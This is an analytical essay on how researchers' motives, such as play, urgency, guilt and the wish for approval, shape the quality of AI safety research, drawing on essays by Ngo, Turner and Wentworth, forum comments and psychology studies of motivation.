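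Benson-Tilsen distinguishes three kinds of thinking to explain what worries him. In "urgent fake thinking", people go through the motions, for example by answering rehearsed questions with rehearsed arguments from a blog post. They take in little information and don't notice contradictions. In "urgent real thinking", people start from how they want the world to go and work out how to get there, including any science this requires. "Playful thinking", such as guessing what the octopus was doing, isn't justified by a goal of that kind. He thinks that urgency often leads to fake thinking, and that even urgent real thinking tends to crowd out play. By his definitions, the DeepMind team's focused projects are urgent real thinking. Even the team's exploratory projects are only partly playful, since researchers choose the setting for its resemblance to future AI systems.

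The newcomer objects that play sounds inefficient, because many clever people have said that linear algebra and probability theory are useful for alignment, and concentrating is a faster way to learn them. Benson-Tilsen answers with an example from his own study of math. He stares at a mathematical object until it looks unfamiliar, then changes it, turns it upside down or combines it with something else. This feels like playing, but he thinks he learns the idea more thoroughly and can use it in more places than if he had only checked that he could do the textbook exercises.

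He gives many other reasons under the heading "Highly theoretical justifications for having fun". One is that people's sense of what is interesting contains knowledge that neither they nor their advisers could state, just as a programmer's sense of beautiful code does about good programming. Another is that people who follow their own sense of fun will think about things that others don't, and are less likely to share the errors of whatever group they would otherwise defer to. A third is that play gives people practice in finding problems. Researchers need this practice most in a young field that hasn't yet agreed on its methods, and they get very little of it by studying what they are told to.

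These arguments are mostly about originality, and they are weaker on relevance. A researcher's sense of what is interesting may well include knowledge about which ideas are deep or about to produce results, but it is less clear why it would show which ideas will help with AI risk, since most people formed their tastes before they had heard of that problem.

Taste may not be independent of a community either. One commenter found it "awfully convenient" that the essay's examples of fun involved physics and mathematics, when most people prefer sport, drawing or dancing. Another had enjoyed riding bikes as a child without wondering how the gears worked. They learned the intellectual kind of fun in their early teens, after reading in Richard Feynman's books and the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, that this is what clever people do. Benson-Tilsen agreed that fun is broader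 than playful thinking, and in some ways deeper, but denied that he was recommending mathematics because it is useful for alignment. But if people can learn to enjoy puzzles because a group admires those who do, an interest that feels like a person's own may have begun as a wish for approval.

The advice is also hard to act on. At the end of the dialogue, the newcomer promises to have more fun with mathematics because it seems useful for learning. Benson-Tilsen replies "Ack", since someone who plays in order to reduce AI risk is again justifying everything by the goal. He intends his reasons only as "signposts" to help people leave that frame of mind. One reader said that trying to force playful thinking had made things worse.

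In practice he asks for fairly little. He would consider it sane to turn down a two-year surfing holiday because alignment was too urgent. He objects when people stop thinking about things that fascinate them because they can't see how those things help. For people who have forgotten how to play, he suggests a long walk without electronics, looking at things until one seems odd or beautiful. All of this is compatible with a full-time job on an approved problem. He even hopes protecting play would make room for people who thrive on intense, goal-directed work. When such people make others feel they must be equally intense, the others push back by discouraging intensity in general. People who could openly protect their own play would have less need to do this.

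### Ngo's alternative

Ngo proposes cultivating traits that are good in almost any circumstances, such as virtue, emotional health and fundamental knowledge, instead of recruiting people to goals. He expects that people with these traits will typically benefit the world, even if they miss considerations as important as those A raises.

Ngo offers two hypothetical examples. The first is an AI capabilities researcher of ten years ago who cares much more about fundamental knowledge than about citations. He thinks this person might well have invented mechanistic interpretability without thinking about safety. The second is a capabilities researcher at OpenAI who has no particular interest in safety but has great integrity, and who blows the whistle on the company's non-disparagement agreements, in which departing employees promised not to criticise it.

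The first example supports less than it seems to, because it doesn't compare the right motives. Citations are a form of approval, so the researcher who ignores them lacks a social motive. She should also be compared with a researcher who has a top-down motive, such as wanting to see inside neural networks because she is worried about what they might do. Both might have invented the same methods, and the actual history of the subject is better evidence than an imaginary researcher. The second example is about conduct rather than research. A whistleblower may do a lot of good, but whistleblowing doesn't make anyone's papers sounder, more original or more relevant. The example does support Ngo's broader claim that people can help with AI safety without aiming at it.

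On emotional health, Ngo predicts that people with little internal conflict would respond to A's corrections with something like "thanks for helping me". He warns readers not to adopt this attitude directly, because they would probably suppress their resentment instead. As with play, people benefit only if they have actually changed.

In *What just happened?*, his history of how alignment researchers helped to advance AI capabilities, he hopes that a few courageous people will go further and become emotionally, socially and financially independent of the field, so that they can think clearly about what went wrong. He suspects that many of them should first panic less about how soon AGI will arrive, and expects courage and integrity to make their work far more valuable fairly quickly. This advice is hard to follow, and he doesn't explain how researchers without savings would do so. Those who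 followed it would also lose the company and encouragement that, on the opposing view, keep people working on hard problems at all.

### What people remember

Ngo's own career is one piece of evidence. In 2019 he was on DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, where he, Jan Leike and Miljan Martic worked on training virtual characters to follow instructions in ordinary language. He recalls in *What just happened?* that he was "very unproductive", which he now attributes to alienation from the work. He says the project reflected a belief, among the few people at DeepMind thinking seriously about AGI, that an AI would need a real or simulated body.

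A former research associate at the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, recalls joining in the hope of doing the mathematics of decision theory and finding less of it than expected. There were many email discussions about saving the world, which the associate tried hard to follow but found overwhelming. The associate left the programme later that year.

The former associate may have left because of too much email rather than a loss of interest, so this isn't clearly a case of a goal driving out an interest. The associate later wrote that the topic might not have mattered, and that the emails "could've been anything else, like knitting". There were perhaps several a day for months, on top of a job at Google.

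Ngo's case is also hard to interpret. He mentions it in a single parenthesis and diagnosed it years later, when he had a theory that it would support. He doesn't say whether he felt alienated because he had taken on somebody else's goal, because he doubted that the project would help, or because the work didn't suit him. Only the first reason would support the coercion argument. A researcher who doubts that a project serves the goal may need a better project more than freedom from goals. Nobody knows how productive he would have been that year on a problem he loved.

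Readers of *Please don't throw your mind away* also described their own experiences. One said that two years of "duty" instead of play had eroded both their productivity and the quality of their thinking. Another said they had their best ideas when they were less driven by guilt and obligation than usual. This reader explained that even useful ideas look unpromising at first and need hours or days of work before they lead anywhere, so someone who feels terrible about every hour without impact will give up too soon.

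Before the two years described in the report about duty, the same person spent about six months following whatever was fun, and considers the results the main source of their usefulness as an alignment researcher. Those months began just after the person learned of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and decided to devote the rest of their life to the alignment problem. The most playful period therefore came right after the person took on a very demanding top-down goal, so having that goal wasn't enough to turn play into duty.

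Reports like these show that some people experience what the coercion argument describes. They can't show how common it is, because readers who recognised themselves in the essay were the most likely to comment, and those who work well under pressure had little reason to. They also can't show whether researchers lost interest before or after they stopped getting results, since work that is going badly may start to feel like a duty. People can remember the decline the same way in either case, so telling the two cases apart requires comparing groups of people, as psychologists do in experiments on motivation.

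### Whether character can replace strategy

The case for Ngo's proposal depends on how badly people reason about strategy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project reduces risk by 10 units if three claims about the future are all true, and increases it by 10 if any of them is false. If each claim has an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, and the expected benefit is only about 0.2 units. A researcher who ignores strategy, but whose honest, careful work reliably reduces risk by 2 units, does better. But if each claim is 95 per cent likely, the chance that all three are true rises to about 86 per cent and the expected benefit to about 7 units, so ignoring strategy forgoes about 5 units of expected benefit.

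Wei Dai, who doubts that virtue can replace strategic reasoning, thinks that rules and virtues probably worked better in the past because the world changed more slowly, which gave people time to learn from their mistakes and refine their idea of good conduct. So he wouldn't find a list of virtue's past successes very persuasive.

B's predicament partly supports Wei Dai. To judge whether solving a legible problem will bring deployment forward, B needs to know something about how companies make decisions, and honesty and kindness don't provide that knowledge. Character could still affect how B responds to A's argument. A curious B would ask whether leaders really wait for solutions before deploying, and a B with less to prove might be willing to disagree with A. Ngo's traits would help correct B's deference, but B would then have to do the strategic reasoning that Wei Dai recommends.

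Ngo answers that motives easily distort such reasoning. There are so many possible futures that people can find one in which the work they already want to do helps, and *What just happened?* says that a strong emotional drive to have impact is enough to make them look for it. His main example is the argument from "overhangs", which are resources that developers could suddenly use to make AI much more capable. Some people in AI safety defended faster progress now by arguing that it would use up the easy gains and make later progress slower. According to Ngo, people chose the ingredient of progress they wanted to speed up and assumed that another would slow things down later, but others in the field were finding reasons to speed up that one too.

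He suggests a more robust guide, which is for researchers to assume they are choosing for many people besides themselves, because others may copy them or reach the same decision for similar reasons. He thinks people who followed this principle would be less likely to join an unethical organisation to limit its harm, and would prefer research that rewards deep investigation. But he says applying it always takes individual judgement, and it still requires forecasting. To decide whether everyone in a similar position should follow their curiosity, a researcher has to predict what would happen if they all did. The DeepMind team expects that too many of them will do so anyway.

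Ngo also wants plans that do little harm if they turn out to be wrong. Wei Dai had cited MIRI as an example of bad strategy because it once planned to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" itself, with a small team and possibly just one philosopher. Ngo replied that the plan's first step was to solve agent foundations, not to spend money and computing power on systems that nobody understood. The plan stalled while it was still theory, when it could do little damage. That seems right, but the difficulty of the first step would have kept the plan safe only until someone solved it.

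This matters for Ngo's third trait, fundamental knowledge, because not everyone agrees that such knowledge is reliably good. One commenter put the chance that any given major scientific advance was better made when it was than later at 55 per cent, or 60 at best. The commenter had doubts about atomic physics but was more confident about penicillin, the printing press and better crops, which they credited more to tinkering than to theory. Another commenter argued that scientific insights apply more widely than engineering results, so they may do more to advance AI capabilities. Ngo has some intuitions about why conceptual work helps alignment more than capabilities, but he accepted that there was "a deep gap" here that he would have to bridge. Until he does, the researcher in the example can't count on her reliable 2 units.

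### Convenient virtues and fixed rules

People can interpret virtues to suit themselves, just as they can with forecasts. One commenter pointed out that a person who can't find a loophole in a rule can choose a different rule, or a different interpretation of the same one. A group may easily agree that integrity is very important but disagree about whether it means never lying or making sure others have an accurate picture of all the important facts. People also disagree about whether any moral rule forbids advancing AI capabilities. Each person can pick the position that suits them, and some will conclude that those who disagree lack integrity.

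Another commenter thought the right answers were mostly obvious and that a five-year-old could give them: say true things, don't hide your views, don't accelerate capabilities, don't found capabilities companies. In the commenter's view, the AI safety community's elaborate reasoning hadn't improved on these rules. The rules about honesty seem simple enough for a child, but a five-year-old wouldn't know whether founding an AI company was wrong. That rule depends on a prediction about what AI companies will cause, and many people in the field have made the opposite prediction.

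History doesn't clearly favour simple morality either. A commenter noted that when Jeremy Bentham founded utilitarianism, many of its rivals defended policies that people now consider evil. Thomas Carlyle, for instance, coined the phrase "dismal science" while arguing for slavery against economically minded utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill. The commenter added that people with no ideology also do terrible things when those around them do.

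The best reply to the charge of convenience is that a community can fix its rules in advance. Once a group has formed around certain virtues, its members can't easily swap them for others when an attractive job comes along, because breaking with the group would hurt them. Forecasts of consequences offer less protection because the evidence keeps changing. People who talk themselves into joining an AI company can present the decision, even to themselves, as an honest response to new evidence.

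This seems true of rules such as "don't lie", which a researcher can apply without predicting much. A fixed rule about which research to do would be riskier, because it would be just as hard to change if it were mistaken. The protection also works partly through social motivation. A researcher who turns down the job because her friends would think less of her is acting on their approval, even if the rule is good. Ngo wants to keep that kind of pressure. He asks people to consider how honestly others discuss the field's past mistakes when deciding whom to work for, fund or associate with.

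## The case that seeking approval distorts judgement

Ngo would like people to base their good opinion of one another on honesty, but much of *What just happened?*, which he published in August 2026, is about researchers who went wrong because they wanted approval. The complaint about coercion was that people who push themselves towards an approved goal lose interest and tire, whereas this one is that wanting approval distorts their beliefs. A researcher may love her work and still come to think it sounder or more important than it is, because thinking so keeps her on good terms with people she admires.

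A researcher who seeks approval needn't be lying when she says her work matters. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, replied to Ngo that people rarely decide to help kill everyone for a pile of money. He said their beliefs instead shift until the rewarding action seems harmless, or even helpful. He doesn't think intelligence protects people from this, since clever people come up with cleverer justifications. If he is right, asking researchers whether their work matters won't reveal the problem, because they will sincerely answer that it does.

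### Arguments that can justify almost any project

The value of a safety project depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. As Ngo complains, this makes it easy for people to find a possible future in which the work they already want to do helps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five plausible stories about a project's effect on the risk, and that each is as likely to count against the project as for it. The chance that at least one favours the project is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent. Someone with no stake would report that the stories conflict, but someone who hopes to join the project can stop looking after the first favourable one, and a colleague who checks that story may find nothing wrong with it.

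One of Ngo's examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. He remembers John Schulman, who had been at the company from the beginning, making the case in 2021 for counting it as alignment work, roughly because models that could look things up would be more honest. This was enough to bring in several researchers who cared about alignment. WebGPT then became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose success drew many billions of dollars into AI.

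A commenter who worked at OpenAI at the time, but not on WebGPT, recalls telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was obviously bad. That someone at the same company could see the weakness makes it more likely that the others had a motive to overlook it, but it also shows that the motive didn't sway everyone there. Some of the others may simply have found the argument more convincing than the commenter did.

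Ngo's example from DeepMind relies less on hindsight. People there argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than the company's usual reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, and that speeding up language models would therefore help safety. But alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all scaled up language models and then added reinforcement learning to them, in the form of RLHF. *What just happened?* treats this as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. This inconsistency is useful evidence whether or not RLHF did harm, because judging it doesn't require guessing what would otherwise have happened. However, the argument could also have been sincere, since a person could fear agents that learn everything from rewards in a simulated world and not mind a little reinforcement learning on top of a model that has learned from human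 text.

One commenter pressed Ngo on how he could tell rationalisation from honest reasoning. An obvious way would be to show that a clear-eyed estimate of the costs and benefits comes out against the work, but Ngo said he didn't feel able to do this because the estimate depends on the same unobservable alternatives. He wanted the community to treat appeals to such alternatives as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity, for example by being willing to criticise their boss's research strategy. The commenter preferred a world in which people try earnestly to reason about consequences and sometimes fool themselves, and thought that a norm strict enough to prevent this self-deception would require too much conformity. This objection seems good, since a rule about which arguments members may take seriously would give them one more reason to say what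 the group likes to hear.

The evidence that the incentives exist is stronger than the evidence that they change what people believe. In early 2023 Kulveit's group discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as letting them write out their thinking. The group kept quiet about these ideas because they would have advanced capabilities, and went on with its theoretical work. Kulveit says people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. His group had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has grown since the start of 2026. He suspects the group would have become larger and its members more famous if it had pursued the ideas.

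But his group resisted the incentive. Kulveit thinks most people can't keep this up in a healthy way, and he knows perhaps tens of people who can. Another commenter, who could probably earn ten times as much in a capabilities job, has learned to notice the pull of status and treat it as a trap. Ngo answered that he was writing mainly for people who are close to being able to resist such incentives.

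### Not contradicting powerful people

People can also misjudge work by avoiding certain thoughts about whoever is in charge of it. Ngo calls this sycophancy, a term he takes from a classification by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. He thinks people do this by flinching away from criticising or contradicting the powerful, or from feeling cynical about them.

Ngo uses himself as his main example. In *What just happened?* he says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. In 2022 or 2023 he heard Sam Altman, its chief executive, argue that faster progress in algorithms would help safety by reducing the overhang of computing power. Ngo now thinks he flinched from the thought that he should stop taking Altman's claims at face value. When he later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply of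 computing power, he concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. He was shocked, partly because he had never been able to consider a contradiction that large.

He also went back to an old post by Adam Shimi, one of the few discussions before ChatGPT of how little the community criticised AI companies, and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was scared that the community would alienate OpenAI, and he was horrified to see how sycophantic he had been.

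The vote is better evidence than most memories, because he cast it before he had a theory for it to support. His motive is less certain, since he is reconstructing it years later. He may also have feared alienating OpenAI for strategic reasons, because a company that stops listening to safety researchers might do more damage. It would help to know how he voted on equally harsh posts about organisations he had no wish to please. He also did not always follow prestige. In 2020 he left DeepMind to do conceptual research at Cambridge, with less money and standing. He thinks this deserves more credit than his later departure from OpenAI, which he says happened mainly because a team there dissolved.

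Flinching can mislead other people too. Ngo understands that Paul Christiano opposed OpenAI's strategy of scaling up its language models while he worked there, but can't find any public criticism from him in those years. Christiano had a reputation for careful thought, and his predictions about AI progress were turning out well. According to Ngo, people took this as evidence for OpenAI's research directions and overall strategy, without knowing that he objected to the strategy. Ngo adds that he and most of the other alignment researchers at OpenAI did no better.

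For a time, DeepMind discouraged its researchers from discussing existential risk, according to a commenter who worked in communications and policy there from 2018. The commenter recalls that colleagues monitored everything researchers said in public, and that a controversy led to a stern email or a meeting. Researchers who were asked about existential risk were advised to call it science-fiction alarmism and move on to health or climate. Changing this took months of internal advocacy. The commenter blames middle layers of the organisation, not the top, and still feels too cautious to say much about the distrust between companies.

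Rules like these control what researchers say, and a researcher can repeat an approved view without believing it. But new colleagues hear only the approved view, and may reasonably assume that nobody doubts it.

### Fitting in with senior researchers

For a student, the powerful people are more likely to be well-known researchers than chief executives. Alex Turner describes his deference to them in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022). He wanted to be more like Eliezer Yudkowsky, Buck Shlegeris and Paul Christiano, who knew a lot about subjects such as general relativity and information theory. He studied analysis, geometry and topology partly out of interest and partly because he felt he owed a debt until he could match what they knew. A list of prerequisites also gave him an obvious next step, without which he would have felt adrift.

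One commenter felt "kind of bad" about having encouraged this. They had studied science mainly because it was exciting, and guessed that an hour of applied mathematics or computer science would have been more useful for research. Nate Soares, of MIRI, had told the commenter that learning physics hadn't helped his research much. A student who imitates good researchers can see what they know but not which parts of that knowledge made them good.

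Turner also worried about upvotes, winning arguments and somebody tearing one of his posts apart. He had set out to earn respect because other people's feedback was at first a better guide than his own taste, but he kept seeking respect after that was no longer true. In 2022 Quintin Pope brought him what Pope claimed was a new approach to alignment, which began from questions such as why neuroscientists don't directly stimulate their own brains' reward systems (wireheading). After a few days Turner noticed that he intuitively expected Pope to be broadly right, but hadn't been letting himself think so because believing that anyone could solve alignment would seem insufficiently sceptical.

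This is a clear case of the wish for approval affecting what a researcher believes as well as what he publishes. Turner put the chance that Pope's idea marked a fairly short path to solving alignment at about 5 per cent, and decided that the idea was worth a 95 per cent chance of looking a little silly. He says that earlier he would have waited until he understood every part and could defend it. He calls that attitude "cowardice and social anxiety, dressed up as prudence and skepticism".

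One reader thought the episode was a success because Turner had needed only a few days to change his mind. In the reader's view, a young researcher should build credibility by being careful and then use it on something like this. The reader had also deferred a lot at the start of a PhD, with good reason, since a beginner who gets confused by a paper is usually the one who is wrong. On this view, Turner was right to defer when he began but did so for too long.

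He says he used to gloss over confusing passages in comments by high-status people, assuming that he had misread them. Now he looks into them, and his example is a claim about Pavlov's experiments, that dogs salivate at the sight of food by a hard-wired reflex. He doubted it, searched for about eight minutes and found a lecture in which Pavlov described puppies that had grown up on milk and didn't salivate when they saw bread or meat. But a quick search can't settle most claims about future AI, so a researcher who stops deferring on those has to trust her own judgement, which may be worse than that of the people she deferred to.

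Turner doesn't blame all his mistakes on seeking approval, and he lists his habit of staying with comfortable problems as a non-social one. In 2019 a colleague suggested that he draw up a complete picture of the alignment problem. He felt unready, told himself he should read more papers first, and went on proving theorems because it felt good. He thinks he should have moved on much earlier from impact measures (ways of penalising an AI for large side effects) and from the tendency of AI systems to seek power.

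A commenter asked why Turner regretted his work on power-seeking, which seemed useful. Turner answered that it was better than nothing, but that he couldn't imagine anyone later saying that alignment might not have been solved without it. The commenter could, because others might build on Turner's formal account to design systems with no incentive to seek power. The commenter had also often referred DeepMind researchers to Turner's paper, since a formal conference paper was a better reference for them than the older, informal argument. Turner wrote in 2024 that he had expected the path to AGI to be longer, with real-world robots and a lot of reinforcement learning. Some of his topics may have lost relevance because that forecast was wrong, a mistake he could have made even if he hadn't cared what anyone thought.

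Researchers can also win approval for their independence. One of the first replies to Turner's *Looking back on my alignment PhD* congratulated him on his progress, and he credited some of that progress to a passage in the replier's fiction. Another reader thought the congratulations sounded cultish. Turner is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind and says he doesn't use LessWrong much any more.

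*If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* makes a similar complaint about people on AI safety fellowships. It says they typically absorb the vibes, pick a project and produce something without working out for themselves why the project matters. Its author suspects that a large fraction couldn't explain one route to catastrophe in detail, predict what a leading researcher would say about a new question, or write down their own view and notice where they are deferring to others. These are reasonable tests, but the post gives no results from them, and its author admits to fitting the description and possibly projecting it onto others.

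A commenter on *What just happened?* thought that many junior researchers had copied a topic from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, without understanding why Redwood chose it, and had partly wasted their time. The topic was "control", the study of how to stop an AI from doing damage even if it tries to. Redwood's reasons depended on its own position and on the situation at the time. Short grants and training programmes pushed the junior researchers to start building things on about the third day. They might have done better to spend six weeks reading, but perhaps feared that a mentor or funder would think badly of them. The commenter guessed that mentors would have welcomed the reading, in which case the researchers also misjudged what would earn approval.

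### Status without agreed standards

Deference does less damage in a field with agreed tests, because a newcomer can prove an admired person wrong. AI safety researcher David Krueger explained in *AI x-risk reduction* why he chose a university over a company, and posted an update in September 2022, about a year into his job at Cambridge. According to a comment under the update, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work, lack machine learning's standards of rigour, so trends, personality and celebrity have more influence on which research people value.

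The field was growing fast, and the commenter thought people could gain a lot of status by publishing quickly and claiming large contributions. This would reward them for inventing terminology, using mathematics that impresses without supporting a useful claim, doing philosophy without experiments, and winning insiders' approval. Much of this was a prediction, and the part about celebrity was hearsay. The commenter also thought things might be less bad because people who think they are working on the most important problem in the world may not want to draw attention away from better research to help their careers.

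Krueger argued in the thread that many questions are hard to discuss clearly without formal definitions, proofs or well-described experiments. Others worried that demanding these would discourage work on questions that nobody can yet make precise. The loss would be hard to notice, because nobody can point to the discoveries a rigorous field failed to make. One researcher's rule of thumb was to tolerate looseness in very new ideas, but to insist on precision once there is a large literature in which people talk past each other. Under that rule, whoever is admired at the time would still judge new ideas, where originality matters most.

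John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) describes how a field can drift towards tractable problems. He compares most AI safety researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In his main example, Alice and Bob enter the field through a fellowship or a small grant. Alice works on getting an AI to report what it knows even when people's usual ways of checking fail. After a few months she realises she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. He has some small results to show, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

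Most of a field can end up working on easy problems without anyone misjudging anything. Suppose 50 newcomers choose hard problems and 50 choose easy ones, and that each year 80 per cent of those working on hard problems give up, compared with 20 per cent of those working on easy ones. After two years, 2 people are left on hard problems and 32 on easy ones, so 94 per cent of the remaining researchers work on easy problems. Funders who reward visible progress produce this result even if every researcher is indifferent to approval.

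Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, and his other example involves judgement. Carol works on the same problem as Alice and notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether she could do without accurate sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns to something easier, which she justifies only later. Wentworth thinks that most often she never asks whether the easier work helps, because her friends act as if it does. In this account, she makes the mistake out of discomfort, and her friends' approval keeps her from discovering it.

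Whether this has happened to the field is a separate question. Wentworth mostly takes it as given that researchers are looking in the wrong place. He links to other posts that argue for it and says he isn't trying to convince people who disagree. He also expects anyone who loses one justification to find another, which makes it hard for a researcher to show that she isn't Carol. A hostile reviewer on LessWrong said he was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of MATS fellows, and that much of what he complains about is sensible because people should prefer problems they can make progress on. This reviewer thought the post mostly reflected a difference in taste. Another reviewer found the flinching model insightful but disliked the assumption that good researchers must aim directly at the problem, since they can also follow their curiosity.

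Wentworth would like to recruit people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc and let them form a mostly separate community, where progress on the hard problems would get more attention than it does in the present one. He wants researchers to get approval from people with better judgement, not to stop caring about it, and somebody would have to decide who those people are.

### Approval in universities and companies

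A researcher who left the AI safety community would still have other people to please. In a comment on Krueger's update, one academic agreed with him that researchers can publish most unusual work if they make the effort to make it rigorous. But the academic also thought that computer scientists are too dismissive of speculative and conceptual research, and that machine learning researchers value new algorithms so much that they undervalue careful evaluation and the study of how existing systems fail. Both are central to safety, so a student who wants the approval of conference reviewers may also misjudge important work, though in a different way.

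Universities also lack resources. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. An academic who wants to study such models from the inside may therefore need a company's goodwill. Winning approval from the community's own programmes is no easier, since applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer.

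In companies, approval also affects what researchers can publish. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check, wrote in the comments on *What just happened?* that he now publishes less. He said some of the work is too dull to write up, some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models, and publishing some would mean arguing with colleagues who care more about the commercial race. He also warned people considering a job at an AI developer that its staff might give them one-sided evidence, and suggested they talk to thoughtful outsiders, advice that is more credible because it doesn't help Anthropic recruit.

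However, he doesn't accept Ngo's account of good science. He thinks practical applications are a good way to find out which insights are real, and that Ngo overrates people's ability to recognise progress by argument alone, since relying on argument leaves them open to intellectual fads. Testing methods in practice is a sensible defence against letting approval distort judgements of soundness, because a method either works on the task or it doesn't. It helps less with judging relevance, because Bob's method might pass every test he sets it and still solve the wrong problem.

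Different parts of the AI safety community also reward different things. In the same discussion, one commenter said that in their circle, working at an AI company badly damages a person's reputation, especially if the work is on capabilities. Another thought that company employees have high status in the wider, more professional part of the community because they seem to be the experts and have a lot of money. So a researcher who writes a harsh post about the companies may gain approval from one group and lose it from another.

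### How many researchers this describes

In a 2023 forum discussion, someone claimed that a substantial share of alignment researchers mainly want to make alignment seem legitimate. One commenter guessed that 10 to 20 per cent of the field did, that most of the rest were just trying to make progress, and that those who weren't were fairly open about it. The first person put the share at about 70 per cent, counting by funding and full-time staff.

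Part of the gap comes from who they counted, since the higher figure seems to include people who received a grant and then started a PhD. Rohin Shah, of DeepMind's safety team, estimated that two teams there spent about 10 per cent of their effort on making alignment look legitimate, and about 20 per cent during one earlier project. He thought that work was worth doing.

These are all guesses, and they aren't quite about the desire for approval. Shah meant explaining to other AI researchers why alignment matters. As another participant pointed out, that is different from trying to give the subject high status so that one can feel important and safe in one's career. A person can explain alignment without wanting personal approval, and someone who works only on technical problems may want it badly. If Kulveit is right that approval works by changing what people sincerely believe, even an accurate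 count of those trying to make progress would include some whose judgement it has distorted.

Ngo and Turner give the best first-hand evidence that seeking approval distorts judgement, but they are self-selected. Both wrote after changing their minds, and researchers who wanted approval but still chose good problems have no such mistake to report. Ngo concedes that the money and prestige he gained at OpenAI should make readers more sceptical of him and of the strategies he recommends. Turner's own account is mixed. During the years when he worried about upvotes, he also decided that he would rather be expelled from his PhD than miss an AI safety internship, and he found a new adviser who would let him work on the subject.

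## Whether motive changes the quality of research

Ngo and Turner can describe how wanting approval affected them, but nobody can compare their work with what they would have done for other reasons. Psychologists and economists avoid this problem by comparing many people with different motives, or by randomly assigning people different motives and looking at what they produce. Their subjects were mostly students and employees, and the studies were not about AI safety, but they still test the complaint that an approved goal does harm by coercing a person's other motives.

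### How a borrowed goal becomes one's own

Much of this research uses self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. The theory places motives on a scale from controlled to autonomous. External motivation, such as working for pay, is the most controlled, followed by introjected motivation and then identified motivation. Intrinsic motivation, which comes from enjoying the activity itself, is the most autonomous. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) points out that the full theory has six or seven types.

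For example, *The Necessity of Others Is the Mother of Invention* (Grant and Berry, 2011) used a questionnaire that asked employees why they were motivated to do their work. "Because I need to pay my bills" counted as external motivation, "Because I want to avoid looking bad" as introjected, "Because I think it's important" as identified, and "Because it's fun" as intrinsic.

Two fellows on a training programme might choose the same topic from the same reading list for different reasons. One would be ashamed to tell her friends that she was working on anything else, which self-determination theory calls an introjected motive. The other has read the argument for the topic and agrees with it, so her motive is identified. The community set the goal for both of them, but the theory predicts that the second fellow will engage more fully and keep going for longer, because she experiences the goal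 as her own.

How a community presents its goals could matter as much as the goals themselves. Cerasoli and colleagues note that outside constraints, such as deadlines and budgets, needn't feel controlling if people introduce them in a way that supports autonomy. If a mentor explains why a topic matters and accepts a reasoned refusal, a fellow who takes it on is presumably more likely to do so because they think it matters than to win approval.

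One of Grant and Berry's studies tests this prediction directly, though weakly. They surveyed 111 employees of a water treatment plant in the south-eastern United States and asked supervisors to rate each person's creativity on a 13-item scale. Introjected motivation had a correlation of −0.04 with creativity and identified motivation 0.13. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) After Grant and Berry adjusted for other motives, personality and working conditions, the standardised effects were −0.03 and 0.17. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but neither effect was statistically significant, and a gap of this size could easily arise by chance among 111 people. The questionnaire also counted "Because it's satisfying" as an identified motive, though it sounds more like enjoyment.

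Grant and Berry included these motives only as controls, not to compare them. Their result is too imprecise to show whether guilt makes people less creative than conviction does, which is the most useful comparison for assessing Ngo's argument.

### Whether interest improves the work

There is far more evidence on intrinsic motivation. Cerasoli and colleagues combined 183 samples, with 212,468 people in all, from schools, workplaces and sport. After correcting for unreliable measurement, they found a correlation of 0.26 between intrinsic motivation and performance. The correlation was 0.35 for the quality of performance, such as how good a presentation was, and 0.26 for quantity, such as how many boxes someone put together.

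A correlation of 0.35 is useful but leaves a lot unexplained. If both scores follow a bell curve, then of two people picked at random, the more intrinsically motivated one will do the better work about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if motivation made no difference.

Some of the relationship may come from raters being kinder to people who love the work, since the correlation was 0.39 for subjective measures of performance but only 0.26 for objective ones. The settings were also very different from research. About 93 per cent of the people were in school samples, and a single study supplied 110,991 of them. The 42 workplace samples gave a correlation of 0.34.

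People tend to enjoy what they do well, so none of this shows that interest causes good work. Cerasoli and colleagues accept that each probably influences the other. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to change people's motives and see whether the quality of their work changes.

Teresa Amabile, a psychologist who studies creativity, tested how motive affects creative work in several experiments that Grant and Berry summarise. In one from 1985, young adults who considered themselves creative writers each wrote a poem. Some then concentrated on extrinsic reasons for writing, some on intrinsic reasons and some on neither, before they all wrote a second poem. Poets rated the poems. The writers who had concentrated on extrinsic reasons wrote less creative second poems, but those who had concentrated on intrinsic reasons did no better than the control group, perhaps because they already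 enjoyed writing so much that a reminder added nothing. The experiment is evidence that thinking about rewards can make writing less creative, but not that greater interest improves it.

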